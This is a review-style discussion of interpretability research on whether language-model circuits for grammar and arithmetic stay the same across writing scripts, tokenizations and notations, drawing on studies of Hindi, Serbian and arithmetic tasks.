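A model receives tokens, not letters, and a tokenizer can divide the same word very differently in two scripts. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Malayalam word for "tiger". In Latin letters it is "kaduva", and Llama 2's vocabulary includes pieces of it such as "ka", "adu" and "va". In Devanagari, the script of Hindi, it is कडुवा, and Llama 2 gives each of the five characters its own token. Llama 3 often splits Devanagari further, into the bytes that computers use to store each character, so a token may be only part of a character.

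A change of script changes the tokens, which can affect both ends of an agreement circuit. In pythia-1b, the circuit starts with neurons that detect a plural at the noun's only token. If the noun has several tokens, the model first has to combine them, and the number may only become clear at the last one. At the other end, neurons raise the scores of particular tokens such as "are". The Serbian word for "are" is one token in Cyrillic ("су") and a different one in Latin script ("su"). The components in between, such as the attention head that carries number to the verb, are therefore the most likely to survive a change of script. Even a model with one general rule for agreement might use partly different components for the two scripts.

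### Neurons that favour one language

In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues looked for neurons that are active mainly in one language, then rewrote the text in Latin letters and searched again. They studied four Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

They estimated how often each neuron $j$ is active on tokens of each language $k$, and scaled these frequencies to sum to one across languages. If $P'_{j,k}$ is the result, the neuron's score is the entropy

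$$-\sum_k P'_{j,k} \log P'_{j,k}$$

Scores range from 0, for a neuron active in only one language, to log 11 (about 2.4), for a neuron equally active in all 11 languages of this experiment. The researchers dropped neurons that are rarely active in any language, then kept the 1% with the lowest scores. They selected sparse autoencoder features in a similar way.

Hindi written in Devanagari, in Latin letters with accents, and in plain Latin letters produced three largely different lists of neurons and features, so even removing the accents changed much of the list. Across languages, the overlap between the lists for native and romanized text was typically below 0.3, and the lists for romanized text shared almost nothing with those for English. In Llama-3-8B, the average overlap between native and romanized text was about 0.25. Shuffling the words of each sentence, which destroys most of its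 grammar, left an overlap of about 0.6.

Verma and colleagues tested whether the models understood the romanized text by having them translate it into English. Llama-3-8B's translation quality score fell only from 0.75 to 0.67 for Russian, but from 0.72 to 0.42 for Hindi and from 0.67 to 0.14 for Japanese. Poor comprehension therefore can't explain the low overlap for Russian, but it could partly explain the low overlap for Japanese.

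The bigger problem for our question is how they selected the units. A neuron that responds to plural subjects in every language would have a high entropy, so it would be excluded. The rule for autoencoder features is stricter, because a feature had to be active in at least 98% of the examples in some language, which rules out any feature that responds only to plural subjects. A general agreement circuit could exist in these models without any of its parts appearing in the comparison.

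The lists can also change without any change in how the neurons respond. A neuron that is equally active on Hindi in both scripts will drop off the Hindi list if romanized Urdu or Marathi also activates it. The English results suggest that this happens. Romanization leaves English text unchanged, yet some neurons were on the English list only when the other languages kept their own scripts.

### What happens without those neurons

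Verma and colleagues then replaced the activity of selected neurons with its average in another language and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. In both Llama models, replacing neurons on the lists for both scripts changed perplexity by about 6% at most. Replacing neurons on the list only for the native script had much larger effects. Giving them their average English activity made Llama-3-8B's perplexity on Hindi text almost eight times as high. The same change lowered Llama-3.2-1B's perplexity to about a third of its original value, but only because the model often switched to English, which it predicts better.

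Gemma-2-2B didn't fit this pattern so well. There, replacing the neurons shared by both scripts more than doubled perplexity on Hindi.

The paper's main conclusion is that generation depends most on units that stay the same when the surface form changes. This fits the word-shuffling experiment better than the script experiment. In Llama-3.2-1B, switching off the neurons that were still selected after shuffling multiplied perplexity on Hindi by 2.8 and made the model mix Latin and Devanagari letters within words. Gemma's text remained fluent after the same intervention, and Verma and colleagues conclude that these neurons aren't responsible for syntax. The study is good evidence that models have neurons tied to particular scripts, but it doesn't show that their grammar is tied to a script.

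### The same sentence in two alphabets

In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) compared all the features active at the last token of a sentence and reached a nearly opposite conclusion. The study used 30 Serbian sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, written in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. It tested five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The two alphabets share no tokens in these models, though a sentence has a similar number of tokens in each.

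The active features for a sentence and the same sentence in the other alphabet had an average Jaccard index of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for an unrelated sentence in the other alphabet. These figures vary a good deal with model size.

| Compared with the original sentence | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, other alphabet | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Paraphrase, same alphabet (Latin) | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
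| Unrelated sentence, other alphabet | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

Karne concludes that changing the alphabet matters less than rewording the sentence. This is true of models with at least 4 billion parameters, but in the smallest model changing the alphabet matters more. So the larger models may have learned to treat the alphabets alike, while the smallest one depends heavily on spelling.

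By the last token, the model has processed the whole sentence, so the shared features may represent its topic or meaning and nothing about its grammar. The study didn't intervene on the features to find out what they do.

In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) intervened on word meanings rather than syntax. They had Gemma 2 9B translate a Hindi word into Italian and saved the residual stream at the word's last token. They then inserted it into a prompt that asked for the Italian translation of a Malayalam word with a different meaning. If they inserted it early enough in the network, the model translated the Hindi word instead. The effect was nearly the same at the same layers whether the Hindi was in Devanagari or Latin letters, and this also held when they averaged over several Indian languages. This is evidence that the information the model stores for the two spellings is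 interchangeable.

### A few heads that choose the script

If a model represents content in much the same way for both scripts, some later part has to decide which one to write. Gurgurov and colleagues looked for that part in two Llama 3.1 and two Aya models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They patched single attention heads between native and romanized versions of Hindi and Arabic prompts, and measured the change in

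$$m = \log \sum_{t \in V_{\text{nat}}} e^{z_t} \;-\; \log \sum_{t \in V_{\text{lat}}} e^{z_t}$$

where $z_t$ is the score of token $t$, and $V_{\text{nat}}$ and $V_{\text{lat}}$ are the tokens that begin with a native or a Latin letter. A head that raises $m$ makes the native script more likely, whatever the word.

In Llama-3.1-8B, when the researchers gave five heads in layers 20 to 30 their activity from the Devanagari prompt at every step, the model answered all 70 romanized Hindi test prompts in Devanagari. Doing the same with five random heads had no such effect. Switching from Devanagari to Latin script worked on 77% of prompts. Heads found with Hindi or Arabic also switched the script in most of the other languages tested (Russian, Marathi, Urdu, Greek and Japanese).

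This kind of generality could let an agreement circuit work out that the verb is plural regardless of script and leave the choice of letters to these heads. But Gurgurov and colleagues didn't test whether the grammar stays correct when the script changes. In one of their examples, patching makes the model write a Russian poem in Latin letters, and the poem contains "oni svetit" ("they shines"), where Russian requires "svetyat". This one mistake doesn't show that patching disrupts agreement, because the model may make such errors whenever it writes romanized Russian. Counting agreement errors with and without the patch would be an easy way to check.

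They also argue that Latin script has a privileged place inside these models. When a model converts a word from one non-Latin script to another, decoding its intermediate layers as though they were the last often produces romanized pieces of the word. Saji and colleagues found the same in translation for six of seven languages, all but Chinese. But decoding shows only that the romanized form can be extracted from these layers, not that the model needs it.

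### Why the overlap figures differ

The overlap was below 0.3 in one study and 0.58 in another mostly because the studies counted different things. Verma and colleagues compared the small set of units that best distinguish one language from the rest, and Karne compared every active feature. Both results would be correct if a model shared most of its features between two scripts but still had a few that identify each script.

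The studies also differ in the scripts they use. Both Serbian alphabets are in everyday use, so Gemma has probably seen plenty of text in each. Verma and colleagues romanized their text with software, and the resulting spellings, especially the accented ones, may be rare in training data. Applying both measures to Serbian in the same model would show how much this difference matters.

The claim that Latin script is privileged also fits the finding that romanized text doesn't become more like English. Romanized Hindi is still Hindi, so a model could use Latin letters as an intermediate form without using English words or grammar.

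### Agreement when the tokens change

None of these script studies traced a grammatical circuit, and the agreement studies mostly avoid changes in tokenization. Yao and colleagues and Bayat Makou and colleagues used only single-token nouns, and the 29-language study kept only verbs whose forms differ in the last token. None of the agreement studies tested a circuit found with one spelling or tokenization on the same sentences in another, and none used a model that processes text one byte at a time.

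*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) provides some indirect evidence from a task with invented nouns. After "First, there was one trult. Now there are two", the model should continue with "trults". Tokenizers usually split such words into several pieces. When the researchers built circuits from whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the circuit for subject-verb agreement also handled this task fairly well. But the ordinary word "two" signals the plural, so the model never has to recognise an unfamiliar noun as plural.

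Serbian would allow a direct test because it is written in both Latin and Cyrillic. Researchers could find the head that carries number to the verb in "Ključevi od ormara" and insert its output into the singular "Кључ од ормара". If the model then preferred the Cyrillic plural "су" to the singular "је", the number signal would be independent of the alphabet. If it preferred the Latin "su", the signal would carry both script and number. The singular and plural nouns may have different numbers of tokens, so the researchers would have to align the words by their last tokens.

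### Arithmetic in numerals and in words

Arithmetic is the best-studied case of a change in notation. Kisako and colleagues extracted circuits for ten tasks from five models: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They used EAP-IG, a gradient-based search method, with 500 prompt pairs per task.

| Task | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in numerals | 2 × 12 + 3 | 27 |
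| Arithmetic in words | two times twelve plus three | twenty-seven |
| Word problems | a short story that needs a calculation | a numeral |
| Numerals to words | 2 × 12 + 3 | two times twelve plus three |
| Words to numerals | two times twelve plus three | 2 × 12 + 3 |
| Formula parsing | first term to calculate in 6 + 2 × 5 | 2 × 5 |
| Sentence parsing | head word of the lowest constituent of "many students study" | students |
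| Subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are |
| Pronoun gender | The mother cried because | she |
| Naming a category | roses, and other | flower |

The overlap of connections was low for most pairs of tasks, but relatively high for the two arithmetic tasks and for the two that convert between numerals and words.

The differences are clearer in cross-task faithfulness, which measures how well one task's circuit works on another. The table gives it as a percentage of the faithfulness of the target task's own circuit, calculated from the paper's figures for circuits with 2.5% of the connections.

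| Circuit → task | Llama 8B | Qwen 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 1.7B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in numerals → in words | 94% | 93% | 97% | 88% | 116% |
| Arithmetic in words → in numerals | 90% | 102% | 100% | 95% | 63% |
| Arithmetic in numerals → numerals to words | 47% | 41% | 24% | 13% | 23% |
| Numerals to words → arithmetic in numerals | 71% | 80% | 85% | 67% | 61% |
| Sentence parsing → formula parsing | 24% | 32% | 17% | 20% | −17% |
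| Formula parsing → sentence parsing | 35% | 20% | 24% | 8% | 4% |
| Agreement → formula parsing | 78% | 54% | 70% | 91% | 92% |
| Naming a category → formula parsing | 80% | 54% | 69% | 93% | 108% |

The circuits for arithmetic in numerals and in words are nearly interchangeable, even though the notation of the whole problem changes, including the answer. The exception is Gemma, where only one of the two circuits can replace the other well. Gemma is also weak at these problems, with 67% accuracy on numerals and 41% on words.

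However, these circuits have a faithfulness of only 0.31 to 0.61 on their own tasks, so much of the arithmetic depends on connections outside them. Those connections could be specific to numerals or to words.

The test also scores only the first token of the answer. In words, that may be just "twenty" out of "twenty-seven". In numerals, the first token depends on the tokenizer. Hanna and colleagues note that Llama 3 has a single token for any number of up to three digits, while Gemma 2 processes numbers digit by digit. If the answer is 27, Llama has to produce the whole number in one step, but Gemma only has to produce the 2. When Kisako and colleagues scored whole answers for arithmetic in words in Qwen3-8B, the pattern of transfer hardly changed.

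They also conclude that the task determines the circuit, because calculating the value of "2 × 12 + 3" and writing the formula out in words require different circuits. The transfer figures support this in only one direction. Arithmetic circuits are poor at writing out formulas, but circuits for writing out formulas reach 61–85% on arithmetic, probably partly because they contain spare connections.

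### Whether the two parsing tasks match

The arithmetic results show that a circuit can be largely independent of notation within one domain. A broader hypothesis is that models have a general parser for nested structure, which groups both "2 × 5" in a formula and "many students" in a sentence. Kisako and colleagues found limited transfer between parsing formulas and parsing sentences in either direction, and therefore no clear evidence of a shared circuit. Whether this counts against a general parser depends on how similar the two tasks are.

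The arithmetic and language items have a similar form, with three main parts, two of which belong together. The two prompts in a pair contain the same numbers, or the same noun and verb, but group them differently. In "6 + 2 × 5" the last two numbers belong together, and in "6 × 2 + 5" the first two do.

But the models have to return different things. For a formula, only the first token of the answer counts, and that token is the leftmost number in the group. For a sentence, the answer is the head, the word the rest of the group depends on. In "many students" the head is "students", which isn't the leftmost word. A model could identify both groups with the same circuit and then use different circuits to select the answer.

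A model can also solve both tasks without parsing. For formulas, it can give the first number if the first operator is a multiplication sign, and the second number otherwise. For sentences, it can give the noun if there is an adjective and the verb if there is an adverb. The first shortcut depends on a symbol's position and the second on word class, so we wouldn't expect them to share a circuit even in a model that has a general parser.

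The sentence task also asks for "the head word of the lowest constituent", which tests whether the model can apply linguistic terms. That may have little to do with how it processes grammar when it predicts text. The agreement circuit, which has to track a subject, reaches at most 16% on sentence parsing in any model, while one of the two circuits for converting between numerals and words reaches 65–90% across models. This suggests that sentence parsing relies mostly on following an instruction and copying the right word from the prompt.

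In every model, the agreement circuit does far better on formula parsing than the sentence-parsing circuit does. This is weak evidence for a link between grammar and formulas, because the circuit for naming categories does about as well as the agreement circuit, and completing "roses, and other" requires no parsing of nested structure. In Llama, eight of the nine circuits from other tasks have a faithfulness of 0.40 to 0.45 on formula parsing, while the ninth, for sentence parsing, has 0.12. Much of this transfer must come from connections that serve many tasks. When Kisako and colleagues scored the whole answer in Qwen3-8B, transfer from the agreement, pronoun and category circuits decreased.

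The result is therefore fairly weak evidence against a general parser. A better test would use structures with several levels, have the model return the same kind of answer in both cases, and rule out shortcuts based on a single word or symbol. For example, the model could complete sentences and formulas in which an opening element determines a later one across a nested phrase. Agreement and brackets of different types in code both work this way.

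Kisako and colleagues offer another explanation: models may not parse formulas when they calculate. Working out "6 + 2 × 5" step by step requires knowing which operation comes first, yet the arithmetic circuits are hardly better at parsing formulas than the circuits for naming categories. The models might instead combine several rough rules for estimating the answer. If so, an arithmetic circuit would have no parser to share with language.

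### Circuits for grammar and for other tasks

Hanna and colleagues made a broader comparison, using five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five of their tasks test the form of language: agreement, pronoun gender, negative polarity items, naming categories and plurals of invented nouns. The others test abilities we use language for, such as recalling capitals, comparing years and keeping track of objects. Each circuit had to reach a faithfulness of at least 0.85 on its own task.

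| Pairs of circuits | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both for language form | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both for other abilities | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 and 0.05 (the two directions) |

Circuits for language form overlap only slightly more with each other than with circuits for other tasks. They do transfer better to each other, and the researchers could separate the two groups of tasks by their patterns of transfer. The difference was clearer when they built circuits from whole components or single neurons instead of connections. But the median transfer was 0.11, so a typical circuit for one aspect of language form is of very little use for another, and there is no single circuit for grammar.

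They also found that every circuit includes all of the model's MLP blocks, and that most of the connections shared by all tasks run from one MLP block to another. This shared core made up half or more of each circuit. It could explain why circuits for unrelated tasks all do moderately well on formula parsing, though nobody has tested this by removing the core from Kisako and colleagues' circuits.

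In Llama 3, Hanna and colleagues also extracted a circuit for bare sums such as "25 + 3 =", which contain no words. Its connections overlapped only slightly with those for language form, and no more than usual with those for comparing years, even though addition and year comparison both involve numbers. This is consistent with the transfer between numerals and number words, because adding numbers and comparing them are different operations.
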